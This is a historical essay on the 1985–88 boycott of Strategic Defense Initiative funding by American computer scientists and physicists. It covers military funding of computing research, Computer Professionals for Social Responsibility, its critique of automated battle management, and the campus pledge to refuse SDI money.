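# The Computer Scientists' Boycott of Strategic Defense Initiative Research, 1985 to 1988, and What It Offers AI Safety Researchers

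## Missile defence and military money in computer science before 1985

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars to its critics, was an American research programme of the 1980s for a defence against nuclear missiles. In 1985 and 1986 thousands of academics in the United States pledged neither to seek nor to accept its money. Physicists were the most visible signers. Many computer scientists had a further objection. Computers would have to run the defence, and they doubted that anyone could write software fit for the job. Some signed the pledge. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel in June 1985 and made his reasons public. Others joined Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a society whose members used their expertise to inform the public about computers in war. The episode is a precedent for AI safety researchers who must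 decide whether to take defence money. How SDI worked and who else paid for computing research determined what researchers gave up by refusing in 1985 and what their refusal could achieve.

### The speech and the programme

For decades the United States had relied on deterrence, keeping enough nuclear weapons to strike back after any attack so that no attacker could hope to gain from one. On 23 March, in his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), President Ronald Reagan asked whether the country could instead destroy missiles before they reached American or allied soil. He called on the scientists who had produced nuclear weapons to supply the means of "rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". He offered no design, warned that the work might not be finished by the end of the century, and conceded that a defence paired with offensive missiles could look aggressive.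 The proposal came at the end of a long television address, four-fifths of which dealt with rearmament against the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004).

The president also promised to respect the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. The treaty let each side keep a small ground-based defence but forbade both to develop, test or deploy one in space. Its supporters reasoned that if one side built a missile defence, the other would have a motive to build more missiles, and that a government confident in its defence might be tempted to strike first. The treaty allowed laboratory research, but the United States could not lawfully put a working system in orbit unless the two governments changed the treaty or one of them left it. SDI therefore began as a research programme, and universities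 first encountered it as a source of grants.

The Defense Department established the programme in January 1984 and in April gave it an office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), whose director reported straight to the secretary of defense. According to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1987), the work fell into five areas:

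- sensors to find and follow missiles
- directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams
- kinetic-energy weapons, which destroy a target by hitting it
- systems analysis and battle management
- supporting technology, such as power supplies and protection for satellites

Officials described all of this as preparation for a later decision on whether to build anything.

Their stated goals were more modest than those in the speech. By 1987 SDIO was planning to deploy a defence in three steps. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study that Congress had ordered, the first step would only make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out. The third was to remove the threat of nuclear missiles altogether. The Office's analysts thought a first step might stop between a few warheads and a modest fraction of those attacking. How reliable the software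 had to be depended a good deal on which of these goals it was meant to meet.

### Why computers had to run the battle

A long-range missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to reach its target, and SDIO divided the flight into four phases. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, rockets lift the missile to about 200 kilometres. Its exhaust makes it easy to detect, and a single hit destroys every warhead aboard. In the post-boost phase, a small manoeuvring platform called the "bus" releases the warheads and any decoys. These coast through space, along with debris, in the midcourse phase, the longest of the four. In the terminal phase, the warheads re-enter the atmosphere near their targets, and the defence has its last chance to destroy them.

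SDIO wanted to attack missiles in every phase of flight, so that each layer of defence would leave fewer targets for the next. Waiting until midcourse might multiply the number of objects to deal with by ten to several hundred times. Boost-phase interception therefore offered the largest gain but left the least time.

Within those few minutes the system would have to detect the launches, work out each missile's path, choose a weapon for each target, fire, check whether the shot had succeeded and pass any surviving missiles to the next layer. SDIO expected thousands and possibly hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and the system would have to combine data from many different sensors. Officers could not make so many decisions one at a time, so the plan relied on battle-management software, which SDIO's diagram of the system labelled the brain.

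SDIO's planners wanted computers ten times faster than existing ones, and small and sturdy enough to work in orbit. They also ranked software design among the programme's most difficult problems and wrote that battle management would demand "revolutionary techniques in software development". At a panel discussion in Berkeley in 1986, which Browder, Chandra and colleagues published as *Forum on Military Funding of Mathematics* (1987), the mathematician Michael Shub read out a magazine's list of what the programme wanted, including ten million lines of error-free code. Nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack to find out whether the code worked.

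### SDI's money for universities

SDIO funded university research through its Innovative Science and Technology office (IST), led by James Ionson. In fiscal year 1986, IST had $91 million, or 3.3% of SDIO's appropriation, and it funded more than 90 research groups at over 60 American universities. Advanced high-speed computing was one of its six fields. One group was designing a programming language for battle management. Much of the other work seemed to have little to do with war. In *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Charles described a Cornell engineer who saw SDI simply as a way to pay for research on semiconductor crystals.

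IST chose the programmes but left proposal review, contracts and daily supervision to other agencies. One of these was the Office of Naval Research, which had funded academic science since the 1940s, so a professor could receive SDI money from a familiar agency.

Whether IST also had a political purpose was disputed. When Charles asked Ionson, IST's director, whether the office existed partly to win support for SDI on campus, he called the idea "absolute garbage". But in *Military Funding in Mathematics* (1987), the mathematician William Thurston quoted Ionson as having said that "this office is trying to sell something to Congress", and that a grant to a researcher at MIT would help to sell it. The two remarks do not quite contradict each other, because the first was about support on campus and the second was about support in Congress. Still, the second shows that Ionson saw value in academic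 names apart from the research.

### Who paid for academic computer science

The military had funded much of computer science from the start. The Pentagon's agency for long-range research, now the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), opened a computing office in 1962. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), within two years the agency was giving the field more money than all other federal agencies combined. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that awards grants on the advice of other scientists, became the second-largest funder in the 1970s.

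Clark Thompson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in the magazine *Computers and People* in 1986 that the balance of funding had since shifted too far toward the military. By his figures, NSF provided 69% of the money for basic research in academic computer science in 1976 but only about 31% in 1985, well below the Defense Department's share. The gap was wider when he included applied research. He concluded that the department directed more than half of all academic research in the field. His total for that research included an estimated $25 million from industry, states and other sources, because exact data, he noted in *Military direction of academic CS research*, were unavailable.

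Later figures partly support Thompson. The National Research Council found that NSF supplied 40 to 45% of federal money for basic research in computer science in most years from 1976 to 1995, except for a period between 1983 and 1987. Thompson's 31% for 1985 falls in that period, so it probably reflects a temporary low rather than a lasting decline. His 69% for 1976 looks high compared with the Council's range, partly because he counted only universities, while the Council included company and government laboratories. But universities received about 70% of the basic research money, so even if all of NSF's share had gone to them, the Council's range would give NSF at most about 64% of the academic total.

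The claim that the military directed more than half is better supported. Over the same two decades, the Defense Department provided some 60% of all federal money for computer science research. A little over a third of the department's spending went to universities, according to the National Academies' *Computing the Future*, and universities received 35 to 45% of the federal total. These figures imply that the department supplied between 47 and 60% of federal money for university computer science. A majority in 1985, during a military build-up, is quite plausible, but it was probably small, because NSF consistently supplied about 40% of university research money.

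National averages don't show how unevenly the money was distributed. DARPA had long concentrated its support on a few institutions. Thurston cited figures from the Computer Science Board's *Imbalance between growth and funding in academic computing science* showing that, in the top four departments, NSF support in 1985 averaged $31,000 per faculty member, while Defense Department support averaged $279,000. Richard Karp, the Berkeley computer scientist who chaired the discussion that Browder and colleagues published, said that DARPA alone could "make or break a computer science department".

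### What came with the money

For years the Pentagon funded computer science research without closely directing it. Thompson recalled that a single blanket grant could once support everything from artificial intelligence to theory. Congress began to restrict such funding in 1969 with an amendment from Senator Mike Mansfield, which limited the Defense Department to research that would "directly and apparently relate to defense needs". Mansfield meant the civilian agencies to take over long-term basic science, but in computing they never had the budget to do so fully. That left researchers with one large funder that had to justify each project by its military use, and a smaller one that could fund work for its scientific merit.

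Thompson reported that most of the theoretical computer scientists at Berkeley had just taken a 15% cut in their NSF grant. He presumed that the same had happened elsewhere but gave no figures for other universities. He concluded that even theorists would now have to apply to the Defense Department. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* reported an estimate that the four main federal agencies had nonetheless raised their support for the field as a whole nearly tenfold since 1976. That growth did not reach everyone, and theory had the weakest claim to military relevance.

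Military sponsors had also begun to ask for prepublication review, under which researchers had to submit papers to the funding agency 30, 60 or even 90 days before publication. As far as Thompson knew, agencies first enforced such clauses in the Strategic Computing Initiative, a separate DARPA programme for military artificial intelligence. In August 1985 SDIO's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, went further and announced that university researchers with SDI money could publish only after officials had checked the subject matter for sensitivity. In one of Thompson's smaller examples, a professor refused to send a student's dissertation to Czechoslovakia for fear of offending his sponsor, although it was labelled "distribution unlimited".

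Others found the conditions more acceptable. Karp thought the defence agencies had generally reached a reasonable accommodation with universities, apart from a few episodes involving SDI and the National Security Agency. William Browder, a Princeton mathematician on the same panel, said that military grants in mathematics carried no prior review and were more generous and flexible than NSF grants. Thompson himself gave an example of successful resistance. When DARPA asked chip-design researchers in 1981 to keep foreigners away from their equipment, Caltech agreed, but the faculties at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT refused. He worried about how long people so dependent on the money could keep refusing.

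He also thought the dependence affected which research got done. His main example was computer networks. The Pentagon had turned its ARPANET into a military product, and he predicted that civilians would be left with a "tower of Babel" of machines that could not communicate. This proved too pessimistic, since by 1992, according to the National Academies, an NSF network linked hundreds of colleges and universities. His argument about incentives has held up better. He wrote that computer scientists had good reason to support any large military programme, even one they expected to fail, because it would still pay for some science and criticising it would hurt their own field.

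### The price of refusing

Refusing SDI money was, on paper, a small sacrifice for a computer scientist. Those who signed the pledge could still take ordinary grants from DARPA or the Navy, and IST's $91 million had to cover every discipline from optics to rocket fuel.

Refusing SDI money could be riskier in practice for computer scientists because they had fewer other sources of funding. Mathematicians depended mainly on NSF, and SDI supplied only about a million dollars to their field when Thurston wrote. Physicists drew much of their support from the Department of Energy, although that department also ran the nuclear weapons laboratories. In the leading computer science departments, the main alternative to SDI was usually another military programme. Anyone who wanted to avoid the Pentagon altogether faced an NSF budget that Karp described as frozen. Those willing to take other defence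 grants had to consider that the Office of Naval Research, which handled some of IST's contracts, might also judge their next proposal. No one seems to have measured what individual signers lost, so this was a risk rather than a known penalty.

Graduate students had the least choice about military funding. Thurston described the problem in mathematics, and it was worse where military grants were larger. If a department pooled its grants, students had to live on military money or leave. Without pooling, students whose professors refused military grants were likely to be paid less than other students.

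Established computer scientists were in greater demand than researchers in most other fields. Thompson noted that hundreds of academic posts were vacant and that companies' research was short of people, not funds. Refusing military money therefore put a scientist's research programme at risk more than their livelihood. One well-known alternative was to work at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where researchers could work on computing without pressure to apply to DARPA, as Finn and DuPont found in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020). The group that became CPSR started there in 1981 on an internal mailing list.

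## Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, 1981 to 2013

CPSR's founders came together in 1981, two years before Reagan announced SDI, because they feared that computers might start a nuclear war by mistake. By the time of his speech, they had already argued at length about what computer scientists should say in public. That argument shaped how they opposed SDI and how CPSR later declined.

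### From a mailing list to a national society

Severo Ornstein, an engineer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), had begun his career on SAGE, the computerised air-defence network of the 1950s. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015), he recalled having to specify how one region's computers would hand over a tracked aircraft to the next, though he and his colleagues knew nothing about the subject. He believed that the program had some 100,000 instructions, at a time when people could hardly imagine a program that size working. He later helped to build the ARPANET at a Boston contractor, but wanted to leave as the work there became more military.

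After Reagan's election, Ornstein sent a message around PARC saying that he was worried about nuclear war and asking what others thought. His colleagues did not usually discuss politics at work. Some shared his fear, while others replied that he had no business raising it there or that the country had to be strong. Those who agreed with him began to meet, and researchers and graduate students from Stanford joined them. One was Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who had belonged to an earlier group, Computer People for Peace.

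The group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. Early in 1983, according to Finn and DuPont, it registered as a non-profit organisation, opened an office and started a newsletter. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at PARC, was its first president. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist also at PARC who returned to the subject of military AI decades later, co-directed the Palo Alto chapter. In 1985 Gary Chapman, a former medic in the Army's Special Forces, became the first executive director. Chapman wanted to move the government's computing money from the Pentagon to the National Science Foundation. Ornstein agreed, but thought Congress paid for computing through the military because a senator could easily see the point of a better weapon.

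The founders modelled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members had shown how professionals could take a moral position on nuclear war while speaking as experts. They also copied the physicians' system of local chapters, which chose their own projects. Ornstein later thought the chapter system might have been a mistake. Doctors work everywhere, but computer researchers were concentrated around Palo Alto, Boston and a few other places, so he doubted that small chapters elsewhere could hold together.

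### Wrong, or unworkable?

In 1982 Suchman led discussions about whether members should argue that building military computing systems was wrong, or only that the systems would not work. Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, especially ones about the limits of computers. The case for technical arguments was that computer scientists had no special authority on the morality of nuclear deterrence, but knew better than most officials how large programs fail.

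Smith's view largely prevailed in public. CPSR warned in a newspaper advertisement that computer failure or human error "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war". But the moral objection remained in the society's general statement, which deplored the use of members' skills for weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril". Suchman and her co-director, John Larson, described local meetings as a place to discuss the morality of such technologies, but said members' public comments should deal specifically with the role of computers in nuclear weapons.

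Because CPSR kept to technical arguments, people could join without sharing a political outlook, and outsiders had a reason to listen to its members in particular. Unlike other peace groups, which questioned the ethics of the arms race, CPSR questioned whether the machines were reliable. Finn and DuPont conclude that members gained authority by criticising the products of their own field at the risk of losing contracts or jobs.

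The approach also had drawbacks. An argument that a weapon will fail gives no reason to oppose one that works. It can even help a programme's sponsors ask for more research money, and SDIO was already paying people to work on its software problem. Technical authority also depends on experts agreeing. *Speaking as scientists*, a comparison of the two professions in the SDI debate, found that physicists reached some consensus by appealing to natural laws, while computer professionals remained divided between theory and practice.

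A moral objection would have avoided these problems, since it holds whether or not the system works. But it would probably have split the membership and given the public no special reason to consult programmers. Some CPSR members clearly held both objections. The two are consistent, because a defence that might fail could still make war more likely if a government trusted it.

### The case against Strategic Computing

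CPSR's first major target was the Strategic Computing Initiative. In October 1983 DARPA published its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), for a five-year, $600 million programme. The agency wanted at least a thousandfold increase in computing power, along with artificial intelligence that could see, understand language and reason. It proposed three applications:

- for the Army, vehicles that could find their own way and plan their own actions
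- for the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" to help aircrew overwhelmed by incoming data
- for the Navy, a battle-management system that would forecast events and suggest what to do

According to Finn and DuPont, DARPA's managers had chosen these partly to satisfy the generals and justify the programme to Congress. Gizmodo recounts that some academics doubted such ambitious artificial intelligence was possible, while others feared armies of autonomous robots.

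Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published their critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They published another version in a computing journal in February 1985, and the magazine *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted that version. They objected to relying on automated decisions in critical military situations. They said they did not object to the basic research, military projects as such or artificial intelligence as a technology.

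They began with three trends in warfare. Weapons were becoming more powerful, so mistakes had larger consequences. Planning was moving further from execution, so commanders depended on large, indirect systems of communication. Events were moving faster, so a miscalculation could spread before anyone corrected it. Together these trends had left two countries able to destroy each other in less than an hour.

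Next they restated DARPA's reasoning. Faster battles required computers, but existing computers could not handle unpredictable situations. People therefore had to take over, yet they could not cope with the complexity without computers. DARPA therefore planned to build better computers. Its planners applied this reasoning even to nuclear weapons, giving missile defence as an extreme case in which commanders would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems while facing very great unpredictability.

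The three critics replied that any computer system, with or without artificial intelligence, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations. They cited America's missile-warning system, which regularly gave false alarms. A moonrise had set off one and a flock of geese another. A failing chip had put random numbers into a message about how many missiles were coming. An operator had mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system had treated the simulation as real. Several such alarms had started the early stages of a full alert, but each time people with judgement and common sense had had time to step in.

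The critics doubted that a machine could supply that common sense. In their example, you direct a friend to your house without mentioning fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because your friend will know what to do if they occur. People draw on a vast background of experience in ways that nobody can predict, so the relevant knowledge is very hard to write down in advance. The expert systems of the day, programs built from rules that specialists had supplied, had less common sense than a small child. They were therefore likely to behave strangely when something unexpected happened, and DARPA itself had identified unexpected events as the great danger of modern war.

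The critics also blamed their own profession for encouraging false confidence. Researchers had promised too much to win funding, and when programs failed to "reason" or "understand", researchers had weakened the meaning of those words to fit what the programs did. Officials took the claims literally. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Senator Joseph Biden asked whether an error might provoke the Soviet Union into launching a real attack, and told officials to suppose that the president made the mistake. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, answered that "we might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake". Biden replied that Cooper had just convinced him that Cooper should not be running the programme. The critics concluded that DARPA was looking for a technological solution to a human political problem.

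The parts of this critique based on the artificial intelligence of 1984 are now the least convincing. Its main example of a broken promise was automatic translation, which computers now do routinely, and later systems have acquired much everyday knowledge without anyone writing it down as rules. The argument about time is still more convincing. People caught the false alarms because they had minutes to check them, and a defence that must fire during a missile's boost phase removes most of that time, however good its software is. The critics admitted that people could not decide reliably at that speed either. A supporter of automation could therefore reply that the speed of Soviet missiles determined how quickly decisions had to be made, and that a machine's imperfect decision might be better than none. The critics thought only politics could slow the pace, but did not say how.

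The critics did not persuade most computer scientists. Strategic Computing won broad support in the field, partly because its managers had long experience of funding computer science. Mark Stefik, a colleague of the critics at PARC, wrote in *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985) that the programme was perhaps overscheduled and had problems of definition but was "basically sound". In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky accuses its academic defenders of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". The defenders depended on DARPA, which gave them a motive to support the programme, but they could also have sincerely believed that the research was worth doing.

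The programme lasted ten years and cost about a billion dollars, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. Its results were mixed, and Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI* that many of its goals were premature. CPSR had been right that DARPA was promising too much, but did not stop the programme.

### Taking the case against SDI to the public

CPSR's arguments about automated decisions applied even more directly to SDI, whose software would have only minutes to act. Members took a slide and audio show called *Reliability and Risk* around the country. By 1987 CPSR was also sending its speakers a training packet with a transcript of the show, flyers and articles on its positions. The speakers argued that the software would be too large and complex to trust, that nobody could test it under real conditions, and that an enemy might defeat it with an unexpected form of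 attack.

Speakers also raised issues outside computing. Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter wrote a sample talk arguing that the administration had developed SDI without consulting Congress or its own advisers on foreign policy and arms control. This complaint was about how the government had made its decision, a subject in which computer scientists had no special expertise.

CPSR also published and distributed other people's work. It sold copies of Parnas's essays on SDI software through its newsletter, although he did not share all of its objections to computers in nuclear weapons. In autumn 1985 the newsletter carried Jon Jacky's report on a debate at MIT between four prominent computer scientists about SDI's computing requirements. The national press also covered the debate. In 1988 a CPSR study group published an appraisal of the National Test Bed, SDIO's planned facility for simulating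 the defence.

The most substantial publication was *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*, which Chapman and David Bellin edited in 1987. Berlin and Eric Roberts, later president of CPSR, wrote the chapter on SDI. Alan Borning wrote about computers in nuclear weapons systems and supplied more than 140 references. Jacky noted when the book appeared that Borning and his colleagues had gathered them over about five years.

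None of this involved asking computer scientists to refuse SDI money, and there is no sign that CPSR formally endorsed the pledge. Faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois drafted it, according to the Online Ethics Center. Finn and DuPont do not mention the pledge in their history of the society. It also does not appear among the folder titles for the first 13 of the 96 boxes listed in Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019), although a folder with a title as brief as "Star Wars foes" could include material on it. These omissions do not rule out an endorsement in a newsletter or a set of board minutes.

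CPSR's guidelines said that, as a non-profit organisation, it should mainly educate people and could not introduce or lobby for specific legislation. They did not plainly forbid CPSR to support a promise by individuals to turn down grants, since such a promise was not legislation. In 1986 CPSR's newsletter printed an article by Parnas explaining why he would not work on SDI.

Computer scientists could boycott SDI research without CPSR organising them. In their *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, Clark Thompson, Richard Karp and six others announced their refusal under their own names and encouraged colleagues to join them. CPSR members could sign such a statement. Someone could also agree with CPSR that the software would be untrustworthy and still be willing to take SDI money for basic research.

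### What membership cost

Belonging to CPSR seems to have been fairly safe, at least for its founders. PARC's managers did not support the founders' activism but did not threaten them over it, while chip manufacturers elsewhere in Silicon Valley fired workers who tried to organise unions. Finn and DuPont think it helped that CPSR presented its activism as a moral choice rather than a labour dispute.

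CPSR and its members faced some penalties. In 1983 a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth. Because the military paid for so much research, some members lost professional opportunities, though no one seems to have counted how many. People who worked on defence contracts had more to lose. Members of another Silicon Valley group, the Technology and Society Committee, risked their security clearances. The founders at PARC worked for Xerox, so their experience is a poor guide to what critics faced in university departments that depended on DARPA.

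The most active members sacrificed mainly their time. Ornstein and his wife, Laura Gould, had planned to move to Europe after leaving PARC. They stayed in California because they could find no one else to keep CPSR going.

### After the Cold War

CPSR peaked in 1988–89, with 3,100 dues-paying members and 21 chapters. By 1991 it had 2,100 members, and by 1995 only 1,800. Ornstein blamed the decline on the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989, because the threat of nuclear war no longer seemed immediate. That explains the loss of members better than the loss of money, which began before the Wall fell. Foundation support, which had provided much of CPSR's early funding, had dried up even as membership grew. In the autumn 1989 newsletter Roberts, then secretary, was already describing the worst financial crisis since the founding.

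By then CPSR had begun to work on other subjects. It had taken up privacy and civil liberties almost by accident in the mid-1980s, when Chapman and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and received good articles on both. Members could still use their old methods. They objected to a planned expansion of the FBI's national crime database because it threatened privacy and because unreliable records might implicate the wrong people. The FBI dropped a proposal to track people who had not been charged with a crime, and Roberts said that CPSR's 1988 report had been publicly credited for the decision.

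In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new and well-funded group that defended civil liberties online, gave CPSR $275,000. It was the largest donation in CPSR's history and probably saved it from collapse, but CPSR could spend it only on online civil liberties. The next issue of CPSR's newsletter contained almost nothing about the organization's older concerns.

Several founders objected. Before a leadership meeting in 1991, Winograd wrote that lawyers were doing most of the civil liberties work and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". Ornstein did not see how CPSR's expertise qualified it to comment on most of these problems. Both were applying the principle behind Smith's position in 1982, that computer professionals should speak about what they knew. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on reliability, since the military still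 depended on computers. Winograd suggested splitting CPSR into two organisations, one for civil liberties and one for left-wing computer professionals.

CPSR stayed together, but its most effective work moved to Washington. Marc Rotenberg, who ran its office there, lobbied officials directly, which the early guidelines had discouraged, and he often succeeded. In 1994 CPSR helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which he led. By then CPSR had spent the Electronic Frontier Foundation's money. It continued for almost two more decades with a shrinking membership.

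CPSR dissolved in May 2013. The announcement, in the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, attributed the loss of members partly to a general decline in participatory organisations. It also dated CPSR's opposition to Strategic Computing to 1981, two years before that programme existed. CPSR gave its last award for social responsibility to Chapman, who had died in 2010.

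## The campus pledge to refuse SDI money, 1985 to 1986

While CPSR's speakers tried to make the public distrust SDI, four physicists asked their colleagues to turn down its money. Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright started a petition at Cornell University in 1985, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois. The two petitions soon merged into a single pledge, which went to computer science departments as well as to physics and engineering. About 6,500 academics signed it within a year.

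### From recruitment to refusal

IST, SDIO's office for university research, began recruiting academics in earnest in the spring of 1985. It received about 3,000 inquiries. According to Science for the People's *Science and the Military* (1988), IST staff called the response "immediate and overwhelming" in a briefing document for prospective researchers. They read a good deal into the inquiries, since a scientist can ask about a grant without supporting the programme behind it.

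Ionson, its director, told a meeting of university researchers in March that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program", according to MIT's president, Paul Gray. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reported Gray's complaint about the remarks in July. Ionson also angered the presidents of Caltech, MIT and Stanford by naming their universities as members of SDI research consortiums. Physics Today later recounted that the presidents replied that the real members were individual researchers or semi-autonomous centres such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

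Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Gronlund, a graduate student there, began campaigning against SDI grants in May and took a petition to the faculty in mid-June. Some of SDI's opponents at Cornell had first wanted the university to ban the research altogether. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, told Physics Today that they had backed off. He believed they had seen that a ban on political and moral grounds would be an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. Ballantyne was guessing at their motives, but the decision to stop seeking a ban mattered because the campaign became one of individual refusal. Ann Krumboltz of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an arms control group, called the campaign "totally spontaneous" and said that groups like hers had neither sponsored nor organised it.

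In the June petition, which Physics Today quoted, Wright and Gronlund wrote that SDI and its political acceptance "depend crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers". They described refusal as a step towards halting the programme. Their argument combined two ideas, that scientists could withhold their labour from SDI and that they could withhold their approval. The merged pledge kept Cornell's promise almost word for word but relied only on the second idea. Its stated aim was to persuade the public and Congress.

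That was the sounder argument, because professors could hardly have deprived the programme of workers. IST's share of SDIO's money was small, and Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to SDIO's director, observed in Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986) that very little SDI research was basic research. Kogut still had some hope of delaying the programme. In October 1986 he told The Christian Science Monitor (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*) that slower growth would give Congress time to reassess SDI, and that Congress would then scuttle it.

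### The case the signers made

*The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018), a case study for ethics classes, reprints the merged text in full. The signers gave four reasons for refusing: a shield over the population could not work, a lesser defence would speed up the arms race, SDI money threatened academic freedom, and taking it would give the programme legitimacy.

The signers said that a defence reliable enough to protect the American population against a Soviet attack was "not technically feasible". They set no time limit on this judgement and didn't explain it, mentioning no laser, sensor or computer program. So broad a claim is hard to defend on the state of technology alone, because it covers machines that nobody has yet invented. A better argument, which the signers didn't state, is that the attacker can keep adapting too and may find a cheap countermeasure to each new system.

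They argued separately that a more limited defence would "only serve to escalate the nuclear arms race", since each side would build more missiles to get through and more defences of its own. It would also endanger existing treaties and make new ones harder to negotiate, they wrote. They also called SDI a step toward the kind of weapons and strategy likely to set off a nuclear war.

Together, the claims that a complete shield was impossible and a partial one harmful left SDI's supporters little room to argue. Worden complained that physicists kept mistaking the programme's aim for a "perfect defense", when officials were looking for a better way to deter war, but this did not answer the signers' argument against partial defences. Some supporters at a seminar in Washington in November 1985 did address that argument, in a statement that Thomsen excerpts. They thought that a sufficiently effective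 defence would make an attack on missiles or cities less likely. They also pointed to the danger of an accidental launch and to the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. The pledge does not answer those last two cases, in which a thin defence might stop a handful of missiles without having to outlast a Soviet build-up. The main disagreement, though, was over how Soviet leaders would respond, on which neither physicists nor programmers had special authority.

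On academic freedom, the signers argued that SDI money was more likely than other funding to restrict open research. They expected unclassified university groups to end up in consortiums with universities and companies doing secret work. They said officials openly conceded that a successful project might become classified, and they warned that export law might restrict sensitive results. Ionson publicly promised that university work would stay unclassified. But IST classed all its university grants as advanced development, according to Robert Krinsky's article in Science for the People, whereas the Pentagon's university research had mostly been classed as basic research or early exploratory work. The new label put the research closer to a weapon, where secrecy was more likely, though it did not by itself make anything secret. SDIO could in principle have met this objection with a binding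 guarantee of openness, but that would not have addressed the other three objections.

### Why harmless research could still help SDI

The legitimacy argument was the one that gave scientists with innocuous projects a reason to refuse. The signers reasoned that SDI's managers wanted prestigious universities on their list to win support in Congress. Anyone who took the money would lend a university's name to the programme, whatever the research was about, so even an opponent of SDI would be helping it politically. The Cornell physicist David Mermin thought universities could not avoid this by announcing their neutrality. He told Physics Today that "no set of disclaimers can neutralize the implicit scientific endorsement" that every application for funding would convey to Congress.

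Ionson's remarks are good evidence that SDIO wanted the names. It is less certain that the names would sway Congress, and the signers offered no evidence on this. A letter in MIT's student newspaper in May 1985 compared professors to missile and aircraft workers, whose influence had swung many votes on weapons, and accused the Pentagon of wanting professors to become a similar constituency. The comparison supports a slightly different argument from the pledge's. Aircraft workers influence votes because their jobs are at stake, and researchers who depend on SDI grants might lobby for the same reason. The pledge was about scientific credibility, which a professor could lend without lobbying anyone.

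Substitution is less of a problem for this argument than for one about labour. If a well-known physicist refuses a grant and a less well-known one takes it, the research may go ahead just as well, but SDIO gets a less useful name. A public refusal can also give members of Congress a reason to doubt the programme, whereas a quiet one only denies them a reason to trust it. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, described the aim in much these terms in October 1985. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985), a Reuters report carried in The Press, reported that he wanted people to hear that scientists as a group did not expect SDI to work.

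The argument that taking SDI money endorses SDI is hard to confine to SDI, because taking any Pentagon money would presumably endorse the Pentagon's other programmes. Chris Moore, a Cornell student, drew that conclusion in 1988 and proposed a broader pledge against military funding. A signer who wanted to keep a Navy grant needed a reason to treat SDI differently. The most plausible reason was that an endorsement of SDI mattered more than usual, because Congress was still deciding how far to take the programme and a new office was openly courting famous universities. Mermin made this point when he said that SDI's "unprecedented political dimensions" set it apart from other sources of money.

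Members of the American Mathematical Society later took up the same argument, voting on a resolution against lending SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy". About 7,000 members voted, and 57% of them approved it, according to Shulman, in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*.

### Scientists making a political argument

The signers wrote as "working scientists and engineers", but much of their case was about treaties and Soviet behaviour. In *Discursive Choices* (2007), a history of the boycott, Rebecca Slayton examines how they crossed the boundary between science and politics. She argues that the language they chose helped them challenge the relationship between the military and universities but also constrained them, and that the identities they formed in the process remained in line with existing institutions.

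The pledge put its technical verdict near the beginning and committed signers only to refusing SDI money. It called SDI "ill-conceived", "misguided" and "dangerous", but never immoral. A Union of Concerned Scientists newspaper advertisement in May 1985 had gone further, calling SDI "morally repugnant". Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard physicist, thought the idea of a foolproof defence insulted his colleagues' scientific judgement more than their moral sensibilities. This emphasis on technical judgement may be why so many people who disliked politics were willing to sign. It also meant that readers might give the signers' views on arms control the same weight as their views on physics.

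Thomsen warns that the public may lose faith in technical advice if scientists blur the line between scientific and political opinion. He thinks signers should at least have read several papers or attended several talks by people with relevant expertise, and considered more than one view, but they did not have to be specialists in missile defence. No one can say how many of the 6,500 met this standard. The physicist Arno Penzias of Bell Labs applied a stricter one to the Union's separate statement against SDI, which he refused to sign because he had not studied the programme and thought scientists should wait for evidence. Robert Wilson, who shared the Nobel Prize with him, signed the statement.

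### What signers promised

The signers pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to join them. They did not give up other defence grants, promise to leave advisory posts or ask universities to forbid SDI research. Read literally, the pledge even allowed unpaid work on missile defence. It had no end date, and nobody was assigned to check whether signers kept it.

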